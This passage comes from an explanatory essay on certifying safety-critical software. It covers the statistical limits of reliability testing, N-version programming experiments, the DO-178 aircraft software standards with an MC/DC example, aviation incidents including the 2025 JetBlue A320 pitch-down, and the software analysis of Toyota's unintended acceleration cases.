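Testing is more practical for systems that rarely have to act, because the time it takes depends on the number of inputs. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a month could be tested to the same standard in 16 days, if each test took a tenth of a second. Flight controls handle ten or more inputs every second, so engineers can't compress years of flight into a short test in this way.

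Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar limit in 1993 by a Bayesian argument, which starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it with evidence. Suppose an assessor begins with no opinion, treating every failure rate as equally likely, and then sees t hours without a failure. The probability that the program survives another x hours is

t / (t + x).

After 1,000 perfect hours, the assessor should therefore give the program only an even chance of surviving 1,000 more. The assessor would have to watch about 10⁹ hours of perfect operation before putting the probability of failure in the next hour at 10⁻⁹. An assessor who already had strong grounds for trusting the program could reach that conclusion sooner, but most of the confidence would then come from those grounds rather than the test. In a passage that Daniels and Tudor quote, Littlewood and Strigini concluded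 that engineers might achieve such reliability but not know it until after "a very great deal of operational use".

### Finding and fixing bugs

These calculations assume that the program stays the same, but testers normally repair each fault they find. Reliability growth models use past failures to predict how reliable the repaired program will be. Butler and Finelli applied one of these models to data from an earlier experiment, in which researchers had measured how often programs failed after each repair. One program failed on 98 percent of inputs with one bug removed and on fewer than 0.1 percent with six removed. On average, each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous level.

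A flight control program that receives ten inputs a second handles 360,000 in a ten-hour mission, so the target is 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ failures per input. If each bug continued to be about four times rarer than the one before, 23 repairs would be enough to meet it. But testers would have to find the bugs first, and the 23rd would cause a failure only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs. At ten inputs a second, it would take around 340,000 years to turn up.

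For the six programs in the experiment, the predicted wait for the last bug alone ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, which is shorter than 1.14 million years but no more practical. The prediction is optimistic because it extends a trend from a handful of common bugs to extremely rare ones. It also leaves out new faults introduced by repairs, which the FDA's recall figures suggest are common.

### Programs that vote

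Hardware engineers address a similar problem with redundancy. Three computers with separate power supplies seldom fail at the same time, so a system that needs only two of them to work can be far more reliable than each one alone. N-version programming applies this idea to software. Several teams independently write a program from the same specification. The system runs all the versions together, and a voter selects the majority output.

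If the versions fail independently, the system is much less likely to fail than any single version. Suppose each of three versions fails on one input in a million. The probability that two fail together is about 3 × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 3 × 10⁻¹². With one input a second, Butler and Finelli estimate that the system's probability of failure is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Engineers can measure a failure rate of one in a million for each version. Without independence, the system's probability of failure could be anywhere between zero and about one in a hundred per hour.

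Nancy Leveson, who later co-wrote the account of the Therac-25 accidents, and John Knight suspected that people make the same mistakes even when they work separately. They tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) with 27 programs written by students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The task, which came from an aerospace company, was to read simulated radar reflections, check them against 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another.

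After each of the 27 programs had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran it on a million randomly generated cases and compared its answers with those of a reference program. Six never failed. The worst failed 9,656 times, just under 1 percent of cases, and the average failure rate was about 0.07 percent.

More than one program failed in 1,255 of the million cases, and in two of those, eight programs failed at once. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have implied about 126 cases with more than one failure. The difference was far too large for chance, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence.

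Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works with exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, remembered that the angle between them might be zero but forgot that it might be 180 degrees. About half the faults appeared in more than one program, and programmers from both universities made them. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

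Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They said that the programs were small classroom exercises, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also said their own experiments had given different results.

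In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson explained that the students had tested their programs before submitting them and that the 200 cases served only to exclude unsuitable programs. The students' programs also failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. The UCLA study that the critics relied on had a 64-page specification that prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ. It had counted identical faults, but different faults can also make two programs fail on the same input, and the study's published papers reported no statistical test of whether failures coincided more often than they would by chance. A NASA group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, did run that test on 20 other programs and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

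The critics were right that the programs were small and written by students, and Knight and Leveson had themselves said that the result might not extend to other problems. But the critics had no evidence that a better process would make failures independent. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor changes in how the teams worked would probably do little to reduce the faults that caused shared failures.

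Voting still helped in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Groups of three programs failed on average on 0.004 percent of inputs, compared with 0.07 percent for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the groups' rate would have been roughly 0.0001 percent. Les Hatton, who reanalysed the data in 1997, estimated a smaller improvement of five to nine times, but thought it large enough to justify several versions where failure is expensive. Airbus had already put two different programs in the A310's controls for its flaps and slats (movable surfaces on the wings). If the two disagree by more than a set amount, the system disconnects instead of taking a vote, and the crew can land safely without it.

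A better experiment could reveal that versions often fail together, but it could not rule out joint failures that are rare yet still too frequent for an airliner. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, two would fail together about once in 10¹⁰ hours. Suppose they actually do so once in 10⁷ hours, a thousand times as often. Engineers could watch the system for 100 years, probably never see a joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

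Regulators disagree about how far to rely on different versions of the same software. According to Daniels and Tudor, EASA has said it won't accept careful development alone as protection against a shared fault that disables all the flight controls, although it doesn't strictly require different software. The FAA takes a different view, and in 2022 the agencies were trying to align their positions. Language models have since made extra versions much cheaper, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with large numbers of them. This removes the old objection about cost but doesn't show that the versions fail independently, and versions from the same model might share even more mistakes than versions by different people.

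### The same calculation for cars

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same factor of 3, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it does no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

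Driverless cars will eventually be involved in fatal crashes, so a more realistic aim is to measure their death rate. If that rate were close to that of human drivers, measuring it to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

A large company can approach the first of these distances. At 25 miles an hour, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about 270 times the aircraft target for a single failure condition. By late 2025 Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in American cities, had reported more than 100 million miles with nobody at the wheel. That is a substantial part of 275 million, but only a little over 1 percent of 8.8 billion. Waymo also changed its software over those miles, so strictly, counting the miles from earlier versions needs a justification. Less serious crashes are more common,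 so a fleet can measure their rate much sooner.

### The dispute over statistical claims

Standards bodies disagree about whether to assign a failure rate to software. IEC 61508, a general international standard for electronic safety systems, recommends statistical testing. An advisory annex lists how many failure-free hours a program needs for each of four safety integrity levels, which are bands of required reliability. DO-178C, the current aircraft software standard, gives no guidance on the usual methods of predicting software reliability, on the grounds that the methods available at the time "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

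Daniels and Tudor agree with DO-178C. The standard calculation treats each run of a program like a toss of the same coin, but a program can keep data from earlier runs. In one of their examples, a program with a counter like the one at Yakima, but 16 bits long, works 65,535 times and then fails on the next run. Another program might mishandle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for about 35,000 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. Testing a million copies for an hour each would add up to a million hours without showing what happens in the second hour.

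Ladkin and Littlewood think the statistics can work, but only under conditions that engineers often overlook. Someone must detect every failure, and future inputs must follow the same distribution as past ones. They describe software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs turns on. If that combination never occurred in the old setting but sometimes occurs in the new one, the failure-free record is a poor guide. In another case, developers assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

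Both sides therefore agree that a manufacturer can't just add up hours and declare a program safe. Daniels and Tudor allow that the calculation might suit a simple software interlock that keeps no memory of earlier inputs. The two sides disagree about what to do when a whole system has a numerical target. Ladkin and Littlewood argue that the system's software inherits a target too, and that someone has to show that the software meets it. Daniels and Tudor reply that a number from a bad model gives false confidence, and they would rather use mathematical proof, backed by testing, to show that the program meets its requirements.

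This matters in practice for moderate targets. A claim of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour needs 300,000 hours at 95 percent confidence, which a company with a few hundred devices in use could collect in a year or two. It matters much less for flight controls, because neither side has a practical way to demonstrate 10⁻⁹ failures per hour by testing.

### Evidence from inside the software

Butler and Finelli considered two options and liked neither. Regulators could lower the reliability target to a level that engineers can measure, or they could stop expecting experiments to confirm it. Aviation regulators chose the second option and kept the target. They treat software as a component that has to be correct, and ask how its developers wrote the requirements, reviewed the design and traced the tests.

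Testing alone could not show that conventional flight software was safe, long before anyone proposed replacing it with a neural network. Regulators accepted the software because reviewers could examine how it worked and compare that with what it was supposed to do. A good test record would not be enough to show that a neural network is safe either.

Evidence from inside the software also has a weakness, because it doesn't produce a failure rate. Rushby calls it a conundrum that safety targets are probabilities while the evidence concerns correctness. He describes a possible solution from Littlewood and others, which is to estimate the probability that a program is perfect, meaning that it has no dangerous fault. The probability of failure is then the probability that the program is imperfect, multiplied by the probability that an imperfect program fails. If assessors were 99 percent sure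 that a program was perfect, they could divide the failure rate they would otherwise expect by 100. But they would have to base the 99 percent on their judgement of how well the developers did their work.

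## The DO-178 standards for aircraft software

Regulators ask how developers wrote and checked flight software because testing alone cannot show that it is safe. DO-178 is the main standard for that evidence. Its first version came out in 1982, when computers were beginning to replace cables and dials.

In most airliners before the late 1980s, the pilot's controls moved the control surfaces through cables, rods and hydraulic valves, and a mechanic could trace the whole connection. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, replaced most of these connections with computers and wires. When the pilot moves the sidestick, software calculates how far each surface should move and sends electrical commands to the actuators. In normal operation, it also limits commands that would stall the aircraft or overload its structure.

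Seven computers share this work: two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), three spoiler elevator computers and two flight augmentation computers (AirlineGeeks, *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer*, 2025). One ELAC normally controls the elevators, the panels on the tail that pitch the nose up or down. If that ELAC fails, the other takes over.

### Four versions of the standard

RTCA, an American aviation standards body, publishes DO-178, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes the same text under the name ED-12. According to Rapita Systems, a company that sells testing tools for aircraft software, the 1982 version required developers to verify their software, document it and supply evidence that it was correct. DO-178A (1985) added levels of criticality, so that companies could put less effort into less critical software. It was the current version when the A320 entered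 service.

DO-178B, a complete rewrite, followed in 1992. It set objectives for developers and emphasized traceability much more. DO-178C, finished at the end of 2011, kept most of this and added supplements on newer methods, such as generating code from models and proving properties of programs mathematically. It was still current in June 2026, and no major revision was planned.

The FAA accepts DO-178 as one way of gaining approval, but not the only way. In practice, nearly everyone uses it.

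### What a developer has to show

Before anyone applies DO-178, engineers analyse the whole aircraft to work out what would happen if each function failed. They have to consider wrong or unintended behaviour as well as loss of the function. Wrong behaviour is often worse. For example, a display that shows the wrong speed can mislead the crew, while a blank one is a nuisance.

The worst possible consequence of a failure determines the software's level. The table combines Rushby's figures for DO-178B with those he gives for DO-178C in a later talk, *Explaining Software Certification*.

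| Level | Worst consequence of a failure | Target rate per flight hour | Objectives in DO-178B | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: prevents continued safe flight and landing | 10⁻⁹ | 66 | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 10⁻⁷ | 65 | 69 |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 57 | 62 |
| D | Minor | 10⁻³ | 28 | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | None | None | None |

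An objective states what the developer must achieve and leaves the method open. For example, the developer must show that the software requirements comply with those of the system the software belongs to. The developer then writes more detailed requirements and finally the code, and someone checks that each layer agrees with the one above.

Traceability connects the layers. Critics often say that standards like DO-178 regulate paperwork instead of the product. In *Scientific Certification*, Rushby accepts part of this criticism but defends the paperwork that traceability needs. Without that paperwork, nobody could be sure that the code on the aircraft was the version that passed the tests, or that the tests came from the right requirements.

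For some objectives, the person who checks the work must be independent of the people who did it, and the number of such objectives rises with the software level. The regulator also reviews the project at several stages. In the United States, designated engineering representatives, whom the FAA approves but the manufacturers employ, do much of this review. Rushby admits that this looks like a fox guarding a henhouse, but says that these engineers may know the system better than an outsider would, and that the arrangement gives the FAA far more people to do the checking.

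### Four tests for one decision

This evidence can be very detailed. For example, one objective for level A is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which measures how thoroughly tests exercise a program's decisions. A decision is a point where the program chooses what to do based on one or more true-or-false conditions. The tests must produce both outcomes of every decision and show that each condition can change the outcome while the others stay the same.

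The A320's ground spoilers provide an example. These panels rise from the top of the wings after landing, which destroys lift and presses the wheels onto the runway. They would be dangerous in the air, so the software must decide whether the aircraft has landed. In simplified form, the rule in the early 1990s was to raise them if "A and (B or C)" was true, where:

- A means that the pilot has armed the spoilers.
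- B means that both main legs of the landing gear are carrying weight.
- C means that the wheels are spinning fast.

Three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough.

| Test | A | B | C | Do the spoilers rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | False | No |
| 3 | True | False | False | No |
| 4 | True | False | True | Yes |

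Only A differs between tests 1 and 2, and the outcome changes, so A can change the outcome on its own. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. The number of tests avoided grows with the number of conditions. Ten conditions have 1,024 combinations, but as few as 11 tests can be enough.

A weaker measure might require only that the decision be true in at least one test and false in at least one other, which tests 1 and 2 achieve. If a programmer forgot about the wheels and wrote "A and B", the code would pass both of those tests but fail test 4.

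MC/DC can still miss mistakes. Suppose the programmer made the spoilers rise only when exactly one of B and C was true. All four tests would pass, yet the spoilers would stay down in an ordinary landing, with weight on both legs and the wheels spinning. (Any sensible tester would try an ordinary landing anyway, but MC/DC doesn't demand it.)

Rushby finds three purposes in this objective. The obvious one is to test the code thoroughly. The other two come from a rule that developers must write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercise.

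One of these is to force developers to write detailed requirements. Nobody could work out tests 3 and 4 from "the spoilers shall rise after landing". The requirement has to mention the weight on the legs and the speed of the wheels, so it ends up with much the same branches as the code. In *Scientific Certification*, Rushby reports a view that forcing this detail is the real benefit of MC/DC.

The remaining purpose is to expose code that no requirement calls for. If a programmer had added a fourth condition that wasn't required, tests written from the requirements would probably not show its effect, and a reviewer would find it from the gap in coverage. Experience has shown that such code sometimes runs even when it looks as if it never could.

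A company could meet the objective without getting most of its benefit. Rushby describes an autopilot with an active mode, in which complicated rules decide when to start a roll, and a standby mode, in which it copies its partner. He considered using an automatic tool to generate a test that makes the autopilot start a roll. The tool tends to find the shortest route, which is to put the autopilot in standby and have its partner signal it to roll. This test counts towards coverage but doesn't check any of the complicated rules.

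DO-178B allowed companies to propose other methods that served an objective's intent, but it left the intent of most objectives unstated. A company that replaced MC/DC with another thorough testing method might have lost MC/DC's other two benefits without noticing. A companion document, DO-248C, has since provided reasons for the objectives.

### Rushby's puzzle

The table of levels gives a target failure rate for each level, but the objectives all concern correctness. The target rate for level A is ten thousand times lower than for level C, and it isn't obvious why meeting 66 objectives instead of 57 should reduce failures that much. Rushby summed up the attitude behind such standards as "Because we cannot demonstrate how well we've done, we'll show how hard we've tried".

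The answer he favours is that extra work raises the probability that the program is perfect, or free of dangerous faults. A perfect program does what its requirements should have specified, which may differ from the written requirements that a correct program meets.

The probability that a program fails on any one demand, such as a flight, is q × f, where q is the probability that the program is imperfect and f is the probability that an imperfect program fails on that demand.

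Nuclear regulators have traditionally set q to 1 by assuming that the software in a reactor's protection system is imperfect. They test it until they are confident that f is below about 10⁻³. Aircraft regulators give no credit for hours of testing, which in effect sets f to 1, so q has to be as low as 10⁻⁹.

Rushby doesn't believe that DO-178 achieves anything like this. Even a q of 10⁻⁷ would mean that only one in ten million level A programs ever had a critical failure. He guessed from known incidents that recent aircraft software had a failure rate of around 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse. The flight tests that manufacturers run anyway might bring f down to 10⁻³, which would leave DO-178B with a q of about 10⁻⁴.

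In *Explaining Software Certification*, he argues that a much weaker figure may be enough. The probability of getting through n demands without a failure is

(1 − q) + q × (1 − f)ⁿ.

If q is 1 percent, the first term is 0.99 however long the fleet flies. The program therefore has at least a 99 percent chance of causing no catastrophic failure in the life of the fleet, even though nobody has demonstrated a failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

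That leaves the 1 percent chance that the program is imperfect. Rushby argues that confidence can grow in steps. In the first six months there may be only ten aircraft, with roughly 10⁴ demands between them, and testing has to provide confidence for that period alone. If nothing goes wrong, the experience supports confidence for the next, longer period. Rushby says he has heard certifiers say they will wait a while before flying on a new type of aircraft.

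Rushby's figures for the first step don't quite work. He suggests that flight tests could show that f is below 10⁻³, but a program that failed once in 1,000 demands would fail about ten times in 10⁴. To reduce the risk much, the tests would have to show that f is closer to 10⁻⁵, which takes about 300,000 demands without a failure at 95 percent confidence, far more than any flight test programme includes. The 99 percent doesn't depend on this step, but it does depend on q, and Rushby only supposes that level A achieves a q of 1 percent. He lists finding a good estimate as future work. He also says that his argument fits the American aim of no catastrophic failure in the life of a type, but not a strict target of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

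Operating experience alone would not be enough either. After about 20 years in service, the A320 family had flown about 10⁸ hours without a catastrophic software failure. With no other evidence, that record gives roughly an even chance of another 10⁸ hours without one, and about a 9 percent chance of another 10⁹.

### Does a higher level mean fewer faults?

Level A code has to meet more objectives than level B code, but the little public evidence doesn't show that it contains fewer mistakes. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) quotes a study by Andy German of software on the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport aircraft. German used static analysis, in which a tool looks for suspicious features in code without running it, and found no significant difference in anomaly rates between the two levels. The choice of programming language seemed to matter more. C had consistently high rates,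 while SPARK, a restricted form of Ada, had the lowest, at one anomaly per 250 lines.

This is only weak evidence against DO-178B, because it comes from one aircraft and many anomalies are harmless. Levels A and B also differ by only one objective and by how much of the checking must be independent, so comparing A with D would reveal more. Still, it is awkward that the best-known comparison showed no benefit at the level reserved for the most dangerous software.

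Daniels, who also helped to write DO-178C, complained that there was no public data on defects at any level, 22 years after DO-178B came out. He suggested an experiment with an existing open-source program such as OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic. One team would verify it to level D, while another would verify it to level C and then continue to B and A, and both would count the defects they found. Companies under pressure to cut costs want to drop objectives, and he worried that they might drop one that prevents accidents if nobody knows which ones work.

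### A good record, with an important exception

Rushby wrote in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to software error. Daniels made a similar claim in 2014, when more than 22,000 certified jets were in service, and called the result "comforting and surprising".

DO-178 may not be the only reason aircraft software has been safe. Rushby points out that investigators study accidents thoroughly, that airliners change slowly, and that the few companies that build their systems have long experience. He feared that outsourcing would weaken some of these protections. Crews have also recovered aircraft after software problems. Daniels mentions a Boeing 777 that suffered an upset near Perth in 2005 after a unit supplying flight data failed. The pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally.

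The claim also depends on what counts as a software error. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa A320 landed too fast and with a tailwind on a wet runway in Warsaw. The crew had expected a crosswind and touched down on the right leg first. The left leg touched down about nine seconds later, and until then the wheels, slipping on the wet surface, did not spin fast enough to show that the aircraft was on the ground. The spoilers therefore stayed down, and the thrust reversers, which also needed weight on both legs, did not deploy. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, killing two people.

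This corresponds to test 3 in the earlier example. The pilot had armed the spoilers, but neither of the other conditions was true. The expected result was that the spoilers would stay down, and they did. A developer could have met every objective in DO-178B and delivered the same program, because the mistake was in the rule.

The official investigation mainly blamed the crew's decisions, although it also mentioned the aircraft's design. Daniels counts Warsaw as a case in which software correctly implemented unsafe requirements, so the accident doesn't contradict the claim about software failure. But the program was imperfect by Rushby's definition.

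Warsaw was typical in this respect. According to Rushby, essentially all failures of flight software come from poor requirements, and none from programming errors. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because fuel had stopped reaching them properly, and the crew landed in Amsterdam. Two computers managed the fuel, and the system gave control to whichever was working better. Both had faults, and the system selected the one that could no longer send commands. The backups did not take over because the computers had not reported that both had failed. The logic had followed its rules, which did not allow for this combination of faults.

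The same distinction mattered again after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which software called MCAS pushed the plane's nose down, as it was designed to do.

So DO-178 seems good at preventing the kind of mistake that caused the Tyler and Yakima overdoses, where the Therac-25's code did something nobody had intended. It gives much less protection when the developers are given the wrong instructions. The weak point is the step from system requirements to software requirements, even though DO-178 makes developers trace one to the other.

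### The JetBlue pitch-down of 2025

A more recent incident shows how much DO-178's records can help when something goes wrong. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was flying from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped. It lost about 100 feet, and 22 of the 124 people on board had minor injuries. These details come from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), as reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent archive. The French investigation bureau, BEA, says in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* that the movement lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The crew diverted to Tampa.

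Airbus linked the event to L104, a version of the software in the ELACs. On 28 November, it told airlines to return to the previous version, L103+, and the European and American regulators made this compulsory the same day. Airlines had to make the change before each aircraft's next passenger flight. Airbus estimated that the problem might affect about 6,000 jets, according to Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025).

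EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, describes the worst case as an elevator movement that might exceed what the aircraft's structure can bear. That would be a catastrophic failure caused by the kind of software that gets the most scrutiny. EASA also says a software update introduced the susceptibility. This looks like the pattern in the FDA's medical recalls in the 1990s, where four-fifths of the software faults behind the recalls came from changes made after the first sale. The update's role also weakens any argument from the A320's long record, since the hours flown with earlier versions provide little evidence about a new function in L104.

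Airbus blamed radiation. Its message to airlines, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*, described a vulnerability to solar flares in ELACs running L104. A particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory or processor, changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Software affects how vulnerable a computer is to this, because programs can be written to detect such changes. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, describes how he and his colleagues did this for the landing gear of the Airbus A380. They kept three copies of all critical data, one with every bit inverted, so that the program could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from another.

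Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that the other computers did not cross-check, and that it lacked this kind of protection. He says he is guessing, because Airbus had released nothing further. Regulators had published guidance on the problem years earlier. He was surprised that the upset happened so soon after the update.

Others doubt that the sun was involved. Slashdot's *Was the Airbus A320 Recall Caused By Cosmic Rays?* quotes a Space.com report that solar radiation was unremarkable that day. According to the French bureau's notice, which doesn't mention radiation, the pitch-down probably happened while control was switching from one ELAC to the other. Radiation could still have corrupted one ELAC and prompted the switch, but no investigator has published the sequence of events. EASA's July directive lists an ELAC malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor".

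It is also unclear from public documents whether the fault lay in the requirements or in the code. Ladkin, who wrote with Littlewood about failure statistics, was struck that the makers had a system that worked, developed it further and got it wrong. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* (2025), he also reports that Thales, which builds the ELAC, said it was not responsible for the software behind the function in question.

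Passengers have since sued JetBlue and Airbus. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports their claim that JetBlue already knew about an autopilot glitch that recurred when control switched between ELACs. A court may therefore ask for a fuller account than the public has had.

### Which explanations DO-178 provides

DO-178 goes furthest towards meeting the design demand. A regulator can choose any piece of level A code and ask what it is for, who checked it and which tests it passed, and the developer should have an answer. No single person needs to understand the whole program, as long as someone can account for each part. But the developer's answer only has to explain how the code meets the software's requirements. Other standards cover the analysis of the whole aircraft, which assesses whether those requirements are safe.

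Rushby suggests two ways of narrowing this gap. Developers could use mathematical tools to check the requirements themselves for dangerous combinations. They could also add a monitor, a small separate program that checks a basic safety rule during flight and, if the main program breaks that rule, makes other systems ignore the main program. He suggests the A340's fuel system as a candidate for a monitor. A monitor works somewhat like an interlock, and because it can be very simple, developers have a better chance of getting it right.

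After an incident, DO-178 provides only part of what an investigator needs. Its records let investigators compare what the software did with what it was required to do, as at Warsaw. Within a month of the JetBlue incident, Airbus had identified the suspect software version and told airlines to return to an earlier one, whereas AECL had spent much of 1986 and 1987 revising its corrections to the Therac-25. But explaining what a suspect version did is harder than finding and removing it, and also requires flight recorders, access to the computers and people who know the design.

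DO-178 hardly addresses the operation demand. Pilots are sometimes surprised by what the automation does or mistaken about which mode it is in, and a program could meet all 66 objectives and still confuse them in these ways. Rushby says that certifiers did not treat these problems as part of software certification, even though they often came from poor design.

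## Toyota's unintended acceleration and ISO 26262

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, so nobody outside the company has to examine a car's software before it goes on sale. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), mostly gets involved after something goes wrong.

In the 2002 Camry, Toyota replaced the mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the throttle valve with electronics. The valve controls how much air reaches the engine, and so how much power the engine produces. Sensors measure how far the driver has pressed the pedal, a computer works out how far the valve should open, and a motor opens it. As with the A320's sidestick, a mechanic could no longer trace the whole connection by eye.

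### What the recalls left open

Some drivers reported that their cars had sped up by themselves. In late 2009, Toyota began recalling millions of cars because the floor mat could trap the accelerator pedal, and in January 2010 it began another large recall because pedals could stick. Neither recall concerned the software. By that October, *Toyota Sudden Unintended Acceleration* (Kane, Liberman and colleagues, 2010) listed investigations by Congress, the National Academy of Sciences and an inspector general, and several by NHTSA.

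Between 2000 and 2010, NHTSA received 426,911 complaints from owners about all makes of car. Of these, 9,698 described unintended acceleration, and 3,054 of those concerned Toyotas. These figures come from NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011), which treats complaints as a poor guide to causes. The number of complaints jumped after publicity, but there was no general jump when Toyota introduced the electronic throttle.

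More than half of the reported events involved a large throttle opening (more than 25 degrees) with no known cause. Typically, the acceleration lasted from seconds to minutes, left no fault code and never happened again. Many drivers also said the brakes had hardly worked. Drivers might give the same account whether they had pressed the wrong pedal or the software had failed without leaving a trace.

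According to the National Academies' *Review of NHTSA Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration*, NHTSA wanted to know whether the cars had an unidentified electronic defect. In early 2010, it asked NASA to help.

### NASA's search for a cause

NASA focused on the 2005 Camry, which had a consistently high rate of complaints. NASA's engineers had Toyota's designs and source code, could question the company's engineers, and tested six cars bought from owners who had complained.

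The software team worked from mid-April to mid-August 2010 in two offices that Toyota controlled, one at a law firm. The team had agreed not to take the code away. The code's comments were in Japanese. Each evening, Toyota's staff in California sent the team's questions to Japan, where engineers could work on them overnight.

The program had more than 280,000 lines. According to NASA's software appendix, no single tool finds every kind of fault, so the team used several. Three of them (Coverity, CodeSonar and Uno) did static analysis, the technique German used on the C-130J's software. Coverity gave 418 warnings and CodeSonar more than 2,000, but the team found nothing among them that could cause unintended acceleration.

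The team also used Spin, a model checker, which searches every possible sequence of events in a model of a program for one that breaks a stated rule. Spin found some potential problems, but all of them could occur only with unrealistic delays. The team also built working MATLAB models of the pedal, throttle and cruise control, and checked them against simulators and real cars.

Another tool, aiT, was meant to calculate the longest time each task could take, but it couldn't analyse any of the chosen functions without help. One function was recursive, meaning it could end up calling itself, and the team didn't analyse its timing. NASA said it wasn't clear what recursion meant for the wider problem.

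NASA identified two ways the electronics might open the throttle without leaving a fault code. The first was a pair of electrical faults in the pedal sensors that together looked like a pressed pedal. In one owner's pedal, the team found a partial short circuit caused by a tin whisker, a thin crystal of metal that had grown between two contacts. A second fault of the right kind could, in theory, have opened the throttle. But such shorts would normally have left fault codes, and the warranty records didn't show the expected pattern.

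The other possibility was a software malfunction that opened the throttle while the rest of the engine ran normally and the monitoring system detected no fault. The team looked for a path through the code that would do this and found none.

NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings, but that the lack of proof against them "does not vindicate the system". It thought modern cars were too complex for any reasonable amount of testing or analysis to rule out errors. Toyota had reported 35 million miles of whole-system testing, but owners reported unintended acceleration only about once in 1.4 billion miles. Even if the software had caused every one of those events, the testing would have had only about a 2.5 percent chance of producing one.

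The public heard a firmer conclusion when the results came out in February 2011. The U.S. Department of Transportation announced that the only known causes were sticking and trapped pedals. It was also considering requiring brake override, which cuts engine power when the driver brakes. IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System* quotes the transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, saying there was "no electronic-based cause" for high-speed acceleration in Toyotas, "Period."

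### The source code in Bookout v. Toyota

In 2007, Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry crashed in Oklahoma, injuring her and killing her friend Barbara Schwarz. According to Cole Legal Group's *Toyota Plaintiffs Target Vehicle Electronics* (2013), the resulting lawsuit was the first acceleration case in which lawyers blamed the electronics at trial.

The plaintiffs' main software expert was Michael Barr, an engineer who specialises in embedded software, which is built into products such as cars and pacemakers. He and his colleagues had access to Toyota's code for about 18 months, in a secure room in Maryland and under confidentiality agreements. *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the slides for his testimony, describes in detail how the software could have held the throttle open. His explanation depends on a part of the program he calls Task X.

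1. Task X read the accelerator pedal and calculated how far the throttle should open. It stored the answer in memory, where another task picked it up and drove the motor.
2. An error in memory could stop Task X while the other tasks kept running. The operating system kept its record of active tasks without a backup copy, so one changed bit could be enough.
3. The motor task went on using the last stored number. The throttle could stick open, and the accelerator no longer had any effect.
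4. Task X also contained the car's five fail-safe modes, and most fault codes depended on it. All of these could therefore fail with it.
5. The computer had a watchdog, a timer that restarts it unless the software regularly signals that it is working. But the Camry's software could keep signalling after most of its tasks had died.
6. A separate monitor chip could cut the power, but only after a change in the driver's braking. If the driver was already braking when Task X died, the chip did nothing until the driver's foot came completely off the brake.

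In one vehicle test, a car with its cruise control set to 68 miles an hour went past 90 after the task died, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds. The deaths of 15 of the program's 24 tasks went undetected in at least one test each. These tests show what would happen if a task died, but not how often tasks die on the road, if they do at all.

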